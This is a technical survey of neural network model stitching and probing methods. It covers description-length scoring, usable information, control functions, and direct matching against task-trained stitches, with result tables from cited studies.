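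A stitch with enough capacity can connect layers that clearly do different jobs. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, tried to join very low layers to very high ones, including layers from different architectures. He resized the grid of positions to fit the receiver and used nonlinear stitches, some with a bottleneck to save computation. A network stitched from the lower layers of a ResNet-50 and the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, came near the original models' accuracy on ImageNet.

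Traft wanted to build networks out of existing parts, so a stitch that does extra computation is an advantage. Such a stitch would be misleading as a measure of similarity, because a stitch that replaces several missing layers has to do at least part of their computation. Keeping the stitch affine doesn't remove the problem. Balogh and Jelasity found that affine stitches trained on the task could make very distant layers look highly similar.

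### When the stitched network beats both parents

Some stitched networks in the comparison of DINOv2 and SigLIP2 were more accurate than linear probes on either complete model. A stitch that perfectly translated the sender's representation into the receiver's would only match the receiver's own accuracy, so the extra accuracy has to come from information in the sender that the receiver lacks, from what the stitch learned, or from both.

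Most of the gain in accuracy came from training the stitch on labels. Mai and colleagues joined SigLIP2, as the sender, to DINOv2, as the receiver, after layer 22. When they trained the stitch only to reproduce DINOv2's final features and then fitted a linear classifier on top, accuracy was 50.8%. Training the stitch further on labels raised accuracy to 72.2%. SigLIP2's linear probe scored 53.5%, so the stitched network beat both original models only after the stitch was trained on labels. With the sender and receiver swapped, the network beat both models by 1.2 points even when the stitch was trained without labels.

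The better self-stitched network, DINOv2's, reached 69.9%, which leaves 2.3 points that might come from combining the two models. Mai and colleagues call this knowledge fusion and support it by counting test images. They excluded images that all three networks got right or all three got wrong. Among the rest, the stitched network was right on 241 and wrong on 159 where at least one self-stitched network was right.

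That count is weaker evidence for the stitched network than it seems, because the self-stitched DINOv2 would also come out ahead by the same rule, with 164 right and 149 wrong. A more useful comparison is how many each network got right of the 313 images that exactly one of the self-stitched networks classified correctly. The stitched network got 194 right, 30 more than the self-stitched DINOv2. This is reasonable evidence that the second model contributed something, and repeated training runs would show how much of the 30-image difference was chance.

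Self-stitched networks are a poor control at early joins. After layer 6, self-stitched DINOv2 scored 41.5%, below the 46.7% of a plain linear probe, and self-stitched SigLIP2 also scored below its probe. The added layer could have matched the probe by copying its input, provided its hidden layer was wide enough, so training either failed to find that solution or overfitted. A network that beats such a control hasn't necessarily gained anything from a second model.

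### Scoring a stitch by description length

Accuracy after training doesn't show how much the stitch had to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a score for probes that takes this into account. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that assigns a label probability p, she can send that label in about −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a label with probability 1/8 takes three.

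Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so a fair count of the bits she sends has to include the probe's weights. The online code avoids sending the weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the form of the probe, the random seed and the training procedure, and they divide the n examples into blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_m = n. With K classes, Alice sends the first block using log₂ K bits per label, as if every class were equally likely. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to code the next one. After each block, they retrain on all the labels sent so far, until Bob has the full set.

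By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole sequence of labels is the product of the probabilities of the blocks, each given the blocks before it. Taking −log₂ turns the product into a sum, and the total cost is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{m−1} Σ_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} log₂ p_i(y_j | x_j)

Here p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code, because it predicts most of the data well.

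As an example, take 800 images in four classes and two stitches, A and B. Guessing costs two bits per label.

| Images | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 201–400 | 0.25 | 50 | 1 | 200 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 40 |
| All | | 390 | | 640 |

Both stitches predict the last block equally well, so a score on that block alone would not distinguish them. But B's code is 250 bits longer because B needed more labelled images to predict that well. Guessing throughout would produce a code of 1,600 bits.

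Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code, real | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

For layer 1, the accuracies on the real and control tags differ by less than six points, but the code for the control tags is more than five times as long. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the weights and removes units that the probe doesn't need. It gave similar lengths. With this code, the layer 1 probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control tags.

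The method also separated trained from untrained networks better than accuracy did. In another tagging experiment, the first layer of an ELMo whose weights above the word embeddings were random was only 2.1 points less accurate than the trained one, but its code was 53% longer. The order of layers 1 and 2 by code length also stayed the same across random seeds, while their order by accuracy changed.

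At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the control task than on the real one because a word embedding completely determines a word's control tag but not its real tag, which depends on the sentence. Voita and Titov say accuracy gives the wrong answer here, but the higher control accuracy is correct. Code lengths also show that the control tags take longer to learn. Layer 1 has a shorter code than layer 2, but Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity at layer 2, so description length doesn't settle which layer is best.

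### Description length for a stitched network

To apply the online code to stitching, an experimenter would replace the probe with the stitched network g(s(r(x))) and retrain only s after each block. The images should be new to both networks, because features of familiar training images may separate the classes unusually well. The reference is the number of bits that the intact receiver needs for the same labels. The receiver has no learning cost, since Alice and Bob already have both networks. The excess is then

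L_online(stitched network) − L(intact receiver)

An experimenter would report this figure next to the code lengths for control labels, an untrained sender, and the receiver stitched to itself. No published stitching study seems to have done this.

The method would help most at the last join, where the best stitches do equally well on real and permuted labels. If the sender and the receiver are the same network and the stitch starts as the identity map, the loss on the real labels is very low from the second block on. The loss on the permuted labels is high until the stitch has learned the permutation, because the receiver gives high probability to the wrong labels. But this difference comes from the starting point. Two networks trained from different seeds don't share coordinates, so the identity map has no special role between them. From a random start, the permuted labels might be no harder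 to learn than the real ones.

Poor training can also lengthen the code, just as it can raise the penalty. Overconfidence adds to the length too, since a correct label assigned a probability of 0.001 takes about ten bits to encode. Voita and Titov found similar code lengths for ten versions of their probe, but all ten were small networks with one or two hidden layers and no frozen decoder, so this stability may not carry over to stitching.

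### Plotting accuracy against capacity

An experimenter could also report a curve instead of one number, by raising the rank of the stitch one step at a time and plotting accuracy on the real labels, on control labels and with an untrained sender. If the real labels needed only rank 4 and the control labels needed rank 60, it would be hard to argue that the stitch had learned the real task as an arbitrary rule. A curve can also reveal bad training. When the stitches allowed at each rank include all those allowed at the previous one, the best achievable training loss can't get worse, so if the training loss rises with rank, the optimiser missed a better solution.

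The curve still depends on how the experimenter measures capacity. Rank, kernel size and sparsity restrict a stitch in different ways, and LoRA doesn't fit on the same capacity axis as a linear map. The axis also doesn't measure the receiver's contribution, so two receivers could produce different curves from the same sender because one has upper layers that are easier to steer.

Even a perfect curve can't show that the networks use the same information. Smith and colleagues stitched clustered noise into trained image classifiers. If that noise had only ten tight clusters and were joined at the last layer, an affine map of rank 9 could send the ten cluster centres to any ten points, so accuracy would reach 100% at very low capacity. One labelled example from each cluster would be enough to find the map, so the description length would also be short. By either measure, the noise would look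 like an excellent match for a network trained on photographs.

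## Information encoded in a representation and information recoverable from it

Clusters of noise can stitch perfectly into a network trained on photographs because each cluster identifies a class. Whether this means the noise "encodes" the class depends on the definition of "encode", which researchers use in at least three senses.

### Three senses of "encodes"

Let r(x) be a representation of an input x, and let Y be a label.

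- *Mutual information*: r(x) encodes Y if knowing r(x) reduces uncertainty about Y. The mutual information I(Y; r(X)) is the size of this reduction in bits, for an observer who has unlimited computing power and knows the true relation between inputs and labels.
- *Recoverability*: r(x) encodes Y if a stated family of decoders, such as all linear classifiers, can predict Y from it.
- *Shared format*: r(x) encodes Y in the same way as another network if a stated family of simple maps, such as affine maps, can turn r(x) into that network's representation.

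A small example distinguishes the three. Suppose the input is two independent fair bits, a and b, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A layer of another network outputs the pair (a, Y). The table compares three other representations with (a, Y).

| Representation | Mutual information with Y | Can a linear classifier recover Y? | Can an affine map turn it into (a, Y)? |
|---|---|---|---|
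| (Y, a) | 1 bit | yes | yes |
| (b, Y) | 1 bit | yes | no |
| (a, b), the raw input | 1 bit | no | no |

These pairs are invertible transformations of one another, so they carry the same information and differ only in how it is arranged.

Like the pair (a, b), the pixels of a raw photograph carry at least as much information about the class as any layer does, but Alain and Bengio's linear probe could recover almost none of it from them. Encryption, an example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), is a more extreme case. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt a message, so the encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with any label, even though the encrypted text is useless to any practical reader.

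Whether two networks share a format depends on which maps between them are allowed. If these include the other network's own lower layers, raw pixels share a format with every layer of that network. A 1×1 stitch is much more restrictive because it can't move information between positions. If the grid positions of a convolutional layer are shuffled in the same way for every image, a 1×1 stitch can't undo the shuffle. A linear probe that uses every value on the grid still does just as well as before, because its weights can be reordered to match.

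### Why mutual information gives a trivial answer

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the question of whether a representation encodes a property has a trivial answer. They consider BERT, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector that depends on the whole sentence. Let S be the sentence, R its sequence of vectors, and T a grammatical label. The argument has three premises:

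1. Probing for T means estimating the mutual information I(T; R).
2. By the data processing inequality, computation can't add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
3. Different sentences always have different vectors, so some function recovers S from R. Applying the data processing inequality to that function gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).

Together, these give I(T; R) = I(T; S), so BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, regardless of what BERT has learned.

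The argument also changes which probe a researcher should prefer. A probe's cross-entropy is never lower than the uncertainty that remains about T given R, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing R. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however large. They call Hewitt and Liang's question, whether the representation encodes grammar or the probe has learned the task, a false dichotomy.

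The data processing inequality is a theorem, so only the other two premises need examining. Pimentel and colleagues defend the claim that each sentence has a unique vector by arguing that two sentences are infinitely unlikely to share one, since there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. This would be convincing if the vectors were independent random draws, but a network computes them from its inputs. A layer that outputs zero for every input, for example, would map all sentences to the same vector.

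In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that decoder-only transformers, the design of the GPT models, almost surely give different prompts different vectors at the last position. They assume smooth activation functions, random initial weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient steps. For any two different prompts, the distance between their vectors is then a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. Since some weights give the two prompts different vectors, almost all weights do, and training doesn't change this. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

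The proof doesn't cover BERT, which isn't decoder-only. For decoder-only models, the premise as Pimentel and colleagues state it is false, because it requires each individual word vector to be unique. A decoder-only model computes each vector from the words up to that point, so "the" has the same vector in "the dog" and "the cat". Their conclusion still holds because it requires only that the whole sequence of vectors identify the sentence.

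No such proof exists for the image networks in most stitching experiments. Many of them use ReLU, a non-smooth activation function, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. But a classifier needs much less than a unique vector for each image. If each image has one correct label, a layer keeps all the information about the labels as long as images with different labels get different vectors.

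*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are invertible only on actual inputs, not on arbitrary ones. A stitch can give the receiver vectors that no real input produces, which the invertibility proof does not cover.

The first premise is the most doubtful. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but conclude that mutual information is the wrong goal for probing. They point out that a table assigning each sentence a unique integer has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do. Mutual information assumes an observer who already knows how inputs relate to labels, but we train networks because nobody can write that relation down. Mutual information therefore leaves out the useful work that the layers do.

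Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its vectors at one layer by running the language model on candidate tokens until a vector matches. It recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. This confirms that the vectors encode the prompt, but the decoder includes a whole copy of the model under study, so no one would use it as a probe.

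Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make grammar easier to extract. They say that ease of extraction is hard to define, because even a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. They recommend that future work define ease of extraction.

### Control functions and control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues also propose an alternative to control tasks. A *control function* c removes some of the information in a representation, and the experimenter measures how much this hurts prediction of the real labels. They call the difference the *gain*:

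gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Their control functions replace each BERT vector with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context. One of these functions uses fastText, a set of pretrained word vectors. For each language and representation, they trained 50 deep probes and took the test cross-entropy of the probe that did best in validation. The table gives some of their results for part-of-speech tagging, in bits.

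| Language | Uncertainty before probing | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages. Under the assumptions of Pimentel and colleagues, the true gain can't be negative, because BERT's vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. So even the best of 50 deep probes measured how easily a probe could extract the tags rather than the mutual information.

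Control functions could work for stitching too, and unlike control tasks, they keep the real labels. An experimenter could train one stitch on the sender's full activations and another on a reduced version of them, such as one that keeps only the average colour of the image. The difference in loss would measure how much the rest of the representation helps this receiver.

Pimentel and colleagues have two main objections to control tasks. The first is that giving each word a single random label removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, and makes a lookup table the ideal solution. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since memorisation is part of knowing a language.

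In response, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy with the equation

cross-entropy of the probe = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true distribution p of T given R, and is zero when the two are equal. A low cross-entropy can therefore come from high mutual information or from a small divergence, and Zhu and Rudzicz interpret a small divergence as the probe having learned the task.

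The equation is correct, but it does not justify the identification, because the divergence is also small when a simple probe can easily recover the tags from the representation. If every sentence has its own vectors, I(T; R) is the same for all representations, so any difference in cross-entropy between them comes from the divergence.

Zhu and Rudzicz also derive that selectivity and gain have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, if both use cross-entropy. Their derivation treats the control labels as independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's are not, because the word determines the label and the representation identifies the word. The result still holds for comparisons between probes on the same representation, since the mutual information between that representation and the control labels doesn't depend on the probe.

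The experimental evidence that selectivity and the gain agree is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity and by the gain. The rank correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish (1 means identical rankings). They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within either method gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But all these correlations are near zero, which suggests that the choice of criterion matters a great deal.

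### Usable information

Xu and colleagues offer a definition of ease of extraction. Choose a family 𝒱 of predictors. The uncertainty about Y that remains given X is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can reach:

H_𝒱(Y | X) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[x](y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the label y after seeing x. Let H_𝒱(Y | ∅) be the lowest cross-entropy without any input. The *usable information*, or 𝒱-information, is the improvement:

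I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, this equals the mutual information.

In the example with two bits, let 𝒱 be all linear classifiers with probabilistic outputs. Given (a, b), the best classifier assigns both labels equal probability, so the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit and the usable information is zero. Given (a, Y), a classifier can bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. A layer that turns (a, b) into (a, Y) therefore creates a bit of usable information without adding any mutual information. The data processing inequality does not apply to usable information, which is why usable information can describe what a network's layers accomplish.

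Xu and colleagues also prove that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of their measure if the family of predictors is not too complex and its log-probabilities are bounded. Unlike description length, the measure doesn't depend on how many examples a predictor needs in order to learn.

The choice of family still needs a reason. Hewitt and colleagues describe this choice as a hypothesis about how a network arranges the property. For a linear family, for instance, the hypothesis is that the classes lie in different directions.

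### The stitched network as a predictor family

For stitching, 𝒱 is the stitched probe family defined earlier, {g ∘ s : s ∈ 𝒮}. By definition,

inf over s in 𝒮 of E[−log g(s(r(x)))(y)] = H_𝒱(Y | r(X))

The best stitched cross-entropy is therefore the uncertainty that remains about Y for this family.

Xu and colleagues also require a predictor family to have a property they call *optional ignorance*. If some predictor in the family ever outputs a distribution P, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs P for every input. A predictor can then always ignore the input, so the input can't make prediction worse. Without this property, usable information could be negative.

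An affine stitch on a single vector satisfies the requirement even when the receiver is frozen. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that models satisfy it when fine-tuning leaves no parameters frozen, and Hewitt and colleagues give a frozen first layer as a case that can fail when there are several inputs. In a stitched network, though, the trainable layer comes before the frozen ones. Suppose the stitch produces the distribution P for some input r₀, so that P = g(Sr₀ + c). Replacing the matrix S with zero and the offset c with Sr₀ + c then gives P for every input, whatever the receiver is.

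Other stitches can fail it. A 1×1 convolution with a zero matrix ignores its input and sends the same vector to every position on the grid. It can produce only the predictions that the receiver makes for a uniform grid, and some predictions may need a grid that varies across the image. This problem does not arise when the stitch is just below a layer that averages all positions and feeds a linear classifier.

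Orthogonal stitches only rotate or reflect the representation, so they have no offset and can't map everything to zero. Suppose the sender outputs +1 or −1 by a coin flip unrelated to two equally common classes. The receiver assigns probability 0.9 to class 1 when its input is +1 and to class 2 when its input is −1. An orthogonal stitch can only keep or flip the sign, so the expected cross-entropy is about 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for always assigning the classes equal probability. An affine stitch can reach 1 bit by mapping both outputs to zero if the receiver assigns the classes equal probability there.

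This doesn't invalidate the stitching penalty, since the best cross-entropy is well defined for any set of stitches. But an experimenter who wants to call the penalty usable information should first check that the set includes the constant predictions, or add them.

### Stitching and conditional independence

Almudévar and Ortega use this framework to ask what a perfect stitching score implies about two representations. Let Z₁ be the sender's representation and Z₂ the receiver's. They call the two *functionally similar* for a label Y if neither adds information about Y to the other:

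I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = 0 and I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

They call Z₁ *perfectly stitchable* into Z₂ if some stitch gives the same cross-entropy as the intact receiver. Their main proposition is that perfect stitchability is equivalent to I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = 0. The proposition assumes that the receiver's upper layers predict Y as well as possible from Z₂, and the proof also assumes that stitches can approximate any function.

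If the receiver's representation Z₂ adds no information about the class to the sender's representation Z₁, a flexible enough stitch can do as well as the receiver. The converse is false, because a stitch can match the receiver even when Z₂ does add information. Suppose there are four equally common classes: long-haired dogs, short-haired dogs, long-haired cats and short-haired cats. The sender represents only hair length and the receiver only species. Either one leaves two classes possible, so the best cross-entropy from each is 1 bit. Given hair length, species still provides one bit about the class. Yet if the join is just below an ordinary linear classifier, an affine stitch can reach the same loss as the intact receiver. The same is true with the roles swapped, so the two networks are perfectly stitchable both ways even though they have no information in common.

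The error in the proof is the step from H(Y | Z₁) ≤ H(Y | Z₂) to I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = 0, which doesn't follow because two representations can leave equal amounts of uncertainty about different parts of Y.

A weaker result holds without assuming that the receiver is optimal:

I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) ≤ H(Y | Z₁) ≤ cross-entropy of the stitched network

If the stitched network's cross-entropy is 0.2 bits, the receiver's representation can add at most 0.2 bits of information about the label beyond what the sender's representation contains. This bound is useful when the loss is low, as it often is on CIFAR-10. But an ordinary probe on the sender gives the same kind of bound without using the receiver.

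When each image has one correct label and neither network gives the same vector to images with different labels, both conditional informations are zero. Any two such networks are functionally similar in this unrestricted sense, and each is also functionally similar to the raw pixels. Almudévar and Ortega suggest that a stitch from a layer's output back to its input will probably fail because the layer discards information, but an unrestricted stitch can still succeed for label information. It could send every late representation of a cat to the same stored early representation of a cat, which the receiver would classify correctly.

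Almudévar and Ortega therefore turn to restricted stitches and treat the penalty as usable information. Because no predictor in their family reads both Z₁ and Z₂, this measure is zero in both directions for hair length and species, although a predictor that read both could identify every class. They take the conditional version of usable information from Xu and colleagues, whose theory covers only one input. Hewitt and colleagues extended that theory to several inputs.

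Their extension leads to a better test of what a representation adds to a baseline. In *conditional probing*, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the representation of interest together, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's. They applied this to ELMo, using its context-free word vectors as the baseline. When they probed each layer alone and subtracted the baseline's score, layer 1 scored 0.20 bits on part-of-speech tags and layer 2 scored 0.16. When the probe could also read the baseline, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20. The gap between the layers halved, so about half of layer 1's advantage came from information already in the word vectors.

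A conditional stitch could work in the same way, with an affine map that takes both the sender's and the receiver's activations as input. The best such stitch is never worse than the intact receiver, because the map can copy the receiver's activations and give the sender's zero weight. Any improvement over a stitch that uses only the receiver's activations would come from the sender's. In the example with dogs and cats, the loss would fall from 1 bit to nearly zero.

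Almudévar and Ortega also claim that two representations that are functionally similar on a detailed task are functionally similar on any coarser version of it. This is true when neither representation adds mutual information to the other. It can fail for restricted stitches, because equal losses on the detailed task don't imply equal losses on the coarse one. The hair-length and species networks perform equally well on the four classes, but when the task is only to tell dogs from cats, the species network has perfect accuracy while the hair-length network performs at chance.

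Their results mostly fit the claim. They took networks trained on CIFAR-100's fine classes, froze the lower layers, and trained new classifiers for the coarse classes. Similarity on the coarse classes was almost always at least as high as on the fine ones. They attribute the rare exceptions to training noise. This is plausible because networks trained on the same labels are unlikely to differ as completely as the two in the example.

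In another experiment, they measured, for each pair of layers, how much of the variance in one representation a simple map from the other could explain, in both directions, and kept the lower value. They compared this value with the stitched network's accuracy as a fraction of the intact network's. When the maps explained nearly all the variance, the stitched network almost always kept more than 95% of the intact network's accuracy. But many pairs also passed 95% when the maps explained little of the variance. The pattern held for affine stitches and for two nearly orthogonal kinds. High stitched accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two layers share a format, at least for the supervised image models in the study.

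The propositions are about cross-entropy, but these experiments measure accuracy. A stitched network that predicts the right class but assigns badly wrong probabilities would count as a close match in the experiments but not in the theory.

The theory explains what a stitching penalty measures, but it doesn't make penalties comparable across receivers. Almudévar and Ortega treat the choice of predictor family as a way for researchers to decide what "similar" should mean. In a stitching experiment, though, researchers choose only the stitches. The receiver's upper layers determine the rest of the family, and nobody chose what those layers can decode. Changing the receiver changes the family, so the sender's usable information can rise or fall even if its representation stays the same. Changing the task can also change the result, as in the example of dogs and cats.

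### What successful and failed stitches support

A successful stitch is direct evidence of recoverability, because it shows that the receiver, with a stitch from the chosen family, can predict the label from the sender's representation. This result applies only to that decoder family, and it can also hold when the sender is untrained or the representation is noise.

Successful stitching also gives a lower bound on mutual information. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so the uncertainty about an image's class before seeing it is 3.32 bits. If a stitched network's cross-entropy on new images is 0.4 bits, the sender's representation carries at least about 2.9 bits of information about the class. The raw pixels carry at least as much, so the bound is weak evidence of what the sender learned.

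Successful stitching does not show that two networks share a format. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, networks that represented only colour were successfully stitched into a network that recognised digits. The hair-length network also stitches perfectly into one that represents only species. The stitch only has to produce activations that the receiving network classifies correctly, and these need not resemble that network's own activations.

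A failed stitch can't show that information is absent. The stitched network's cross-entropy has two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y | r(X)) + E[KL(p(Y | r(x)) ‖ g(s(r(x))))]

The stitched network's loss is the sum of the uncertainty that would remain for an unlimited observer and the network's distance from the best possible predictions. Only the first term would show that information is missing, but the experimenter observes only the sum. If the sender outputs two bits (a, b) and only a linear classifier remains above the join, every affine stitch leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the bits differ, even though the sender's output contains both. Nikolaou and colleagues likewise say that when a probe fails on a decoder-only language model, "it is not because the information is missing".

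Stitching can fail even when two networks represent the same things. If the sender is a copy of the receiver with its grid positions shuffled, both hold the same features of every image, but a 1×1 stitch may still fail. Failure can at most show that the networks' formats differ in a way that no permitted stitch can convert exactly, because a stitch that reproduced the receiver's activations exactly would have a penalty of zero. Even showing this requires knowing the lowest loss that the permitted stitches can achieve, and training may not find it, as happened when Mai and colleagues trained an early stitch from a random start.

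## Stitching layers fitted to activations instead of labels

Training a stitch on labels constrains only the receiver's output. Direct matching is stricter because it trains the stitch to turn the sender's activations for an image into the receiver's own activations for the same image. This training uses no labels, so the stitch can't learn the task from them as a probe does.

### The two objectives

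Let t(x) be the receiver's own activations at the join, so that the intact receiver computes g(t(x)). The two objectives are

task-loss matching: min over s of E[ℓ(g(s(r(x))), y)]

direct matching: min over s of E[‖s(r(x)) − t(x)‖]

Here ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, and the double bars denote the distance between two sets of activations. Csiszárik and colleagues found that replacing the label y with the receiver's output g(t(x)) made little difference, but Athanasiadis and colleagues report that the two versions can behave differently.

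For an affine stitch, direct matching by squared distance needs no gradient descent. Run n images through both networks. Put the sender's activations in a matrix A, with one row per image and an extra column of ones for the offset, and put the receiver's activations in a matrix B. The best map is then

M = A†B

where A† is the pseudoinverse of A. If the columns of A are linearly independent, A† = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, and this is ordinary linear regression with the receiver's channels as the quantities to predict. In a convolutional network, every position on the grid supplies its own row. The solution is exact, so a poor result can't come from an optimiser that missed a better one.

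A poor result can still come from too little data. Balogh and Jelasity fitted their maps to 100 images. The last block of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 outputs a 4×4 grid with 512 channels, so 100 images give 1,600 rows for estimating 513 numbers per channel. Rows from the same image also resemble each other, which makes the effective amount of data smaller.

Labels also affect direct matching indirectly, because the receiver learned from them. At the last join, the receiver's scores are Ut(x) + b, which are weighted sums of its channels plus constants. Linear regression fits each channel separately, and the best fit to a weighted sum of channels is the same weighted sum of the separate fits. The stitched network's scores are therefore those of a linear probe on the sender's representation, fitted by least squares to the receiver's scores. If the receiver is 95% accurate, its scores contain most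 of what the labels would have provided, so direct matching at this join doesn't remove the worry about probes.

### How accurate are directly matched stitches?

Csiszárik and colleagues compared direct matching with task-trained stitching on pairs of networks trained from different seeds. On ResNet-20, task-trained stitches came close to the receiver's full accuracy, while direct matching did much worse and its accuracy collapsed at several layers. Direct matching still worked fairly well over a stretch of ResNet-20 and at almost every stitching point in the smaller Tiny-10.

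They also tested Inception V1, an image network, on the face dataset CelebA, where the task is to answer 40 yes-or-no questions about each face. The receiver was always a CelebA network, and the table gives accuracy as a percentage of the receiver's.

| Join after | CelebA sender, direct | CelebA sender, task loss | ImageNet sender, direct | ImageNet sender, task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3b | 98.73 | 99.86 | 95.90 | 99.62 |
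| Layer 4d | 98.80 | 99.91 | 93.45 | 98.42 |
| Layer 5b | 99.92 | 100.08 | 95.57 | 97.02 |

Always giving the more common answer to each question scores 87.63, so these figures look better than they are. At layer 4d with the ImageNet sender, direct matching closes about 47% of the gap between that baseline and the intact receiver, and task-loss matching closes 87%. With a CelebA sender, direct matching closes 90%.

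Athanasiadis and colleagues call direct matching "overly penalizing" because it doesn't account for which directions the later layers use. For an unrestricted affine stitch, I think this objection is weaker than it sounds.

Regression fits each channel separately, so fitting a channel that the receiver ignores does not worsen the fit to a channel that it uses. The objection does hold for low-rank stitches, which cannot fit every direction, and for receivers whose sensitivity to a channel changes from image to image. It holds most clearly when the experimenter uses the matching error as the score. At the last join of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, 502 of the 512 directions have no effect on the ten class scores. A sender that lacked all 502 would have a large matching error but could still supply all the information that affects those scores.

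Two other causes may explain more of the collapses. First, regression produces predictions that vary less than their targets. If a fit explains 36% of a channel's variance, the stitched channel has only 60% of its normal spread, and the receiver's frozen layers may respond badly to such weak activations. Second, errors can grow as they pass through the receiver's remaining layers. If each of 20 layers enlarged an error by a factor of 1.2, it would be 38 times as large at the end. Mai and colleagues measured this kind of growth in large vision models. Their directly matched stitches missed the receiver's activations by about 0.001 at the join, but the final features were much further apart, especially after early joins.

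Csiszárik and colleagues also trained a stitch on the task, starting from the least-squares solution. During training, the stitched network's cross-entropy fell, and so did the share of the receiver's variance that the stitch explained. That share could only fall, because least squares had already maximised it, but the lower cross-entropy shows that the stitch that best fitted the activations was not the best one for the task. They also tried to improve direct matching by weighting some errors more heavily. Weights based on the receiver's gradients, which should pick out the activations that matter to the output, gave no consistent gain. Weights that favoured large activations gave a significant gain on Tiny-10.

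### Stitching distant layers

The main evidence against training stitches on labels comes from stitches between layers that should have little in common. For example, Hernandez and colleagues stitched late sender layers to much earlier receiver layers and got nearly 90% accuracy. To test whether these stitches were "hacking" the receiver, they trained a second set to minimise the squared distance to the receiver's activations. The second set never reached high accuracy, even after thirty passes through the data, compared with four for the label-trained stitches.

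This seems to show that the distant layers match only when labels guide the stitch, though the failure may come partly from how Hernandez and colleagues trained their stitches. They report no exception for corresponding layers, where Csiszárik and colleagues often got good accuracy from direct matching. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of task information, without which a stitch can't give priority to the few directions that matter.

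They also compared how far the outputs of the two kinds of stitch were from the receiver's activations. They expected this error to be many orders of magnitude larger for the label-trained stitches if those stitches were hacking the receiver. In three of four sets of comparisons, it was only about two to three times as large on average, and they called the evidence inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity compared similarity measures on a test with known correct answers. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They stitched every layer to every other layer of the same network, and to every layer of the other networks with the same architecture. Under a good similarity measure, a layer's closest match should be itself within its own network and the corresponding layer in another network. The table shows the percentage of cases in which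 each method found the correct match. I have left out two older similarity measures.

| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Task-loss matching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
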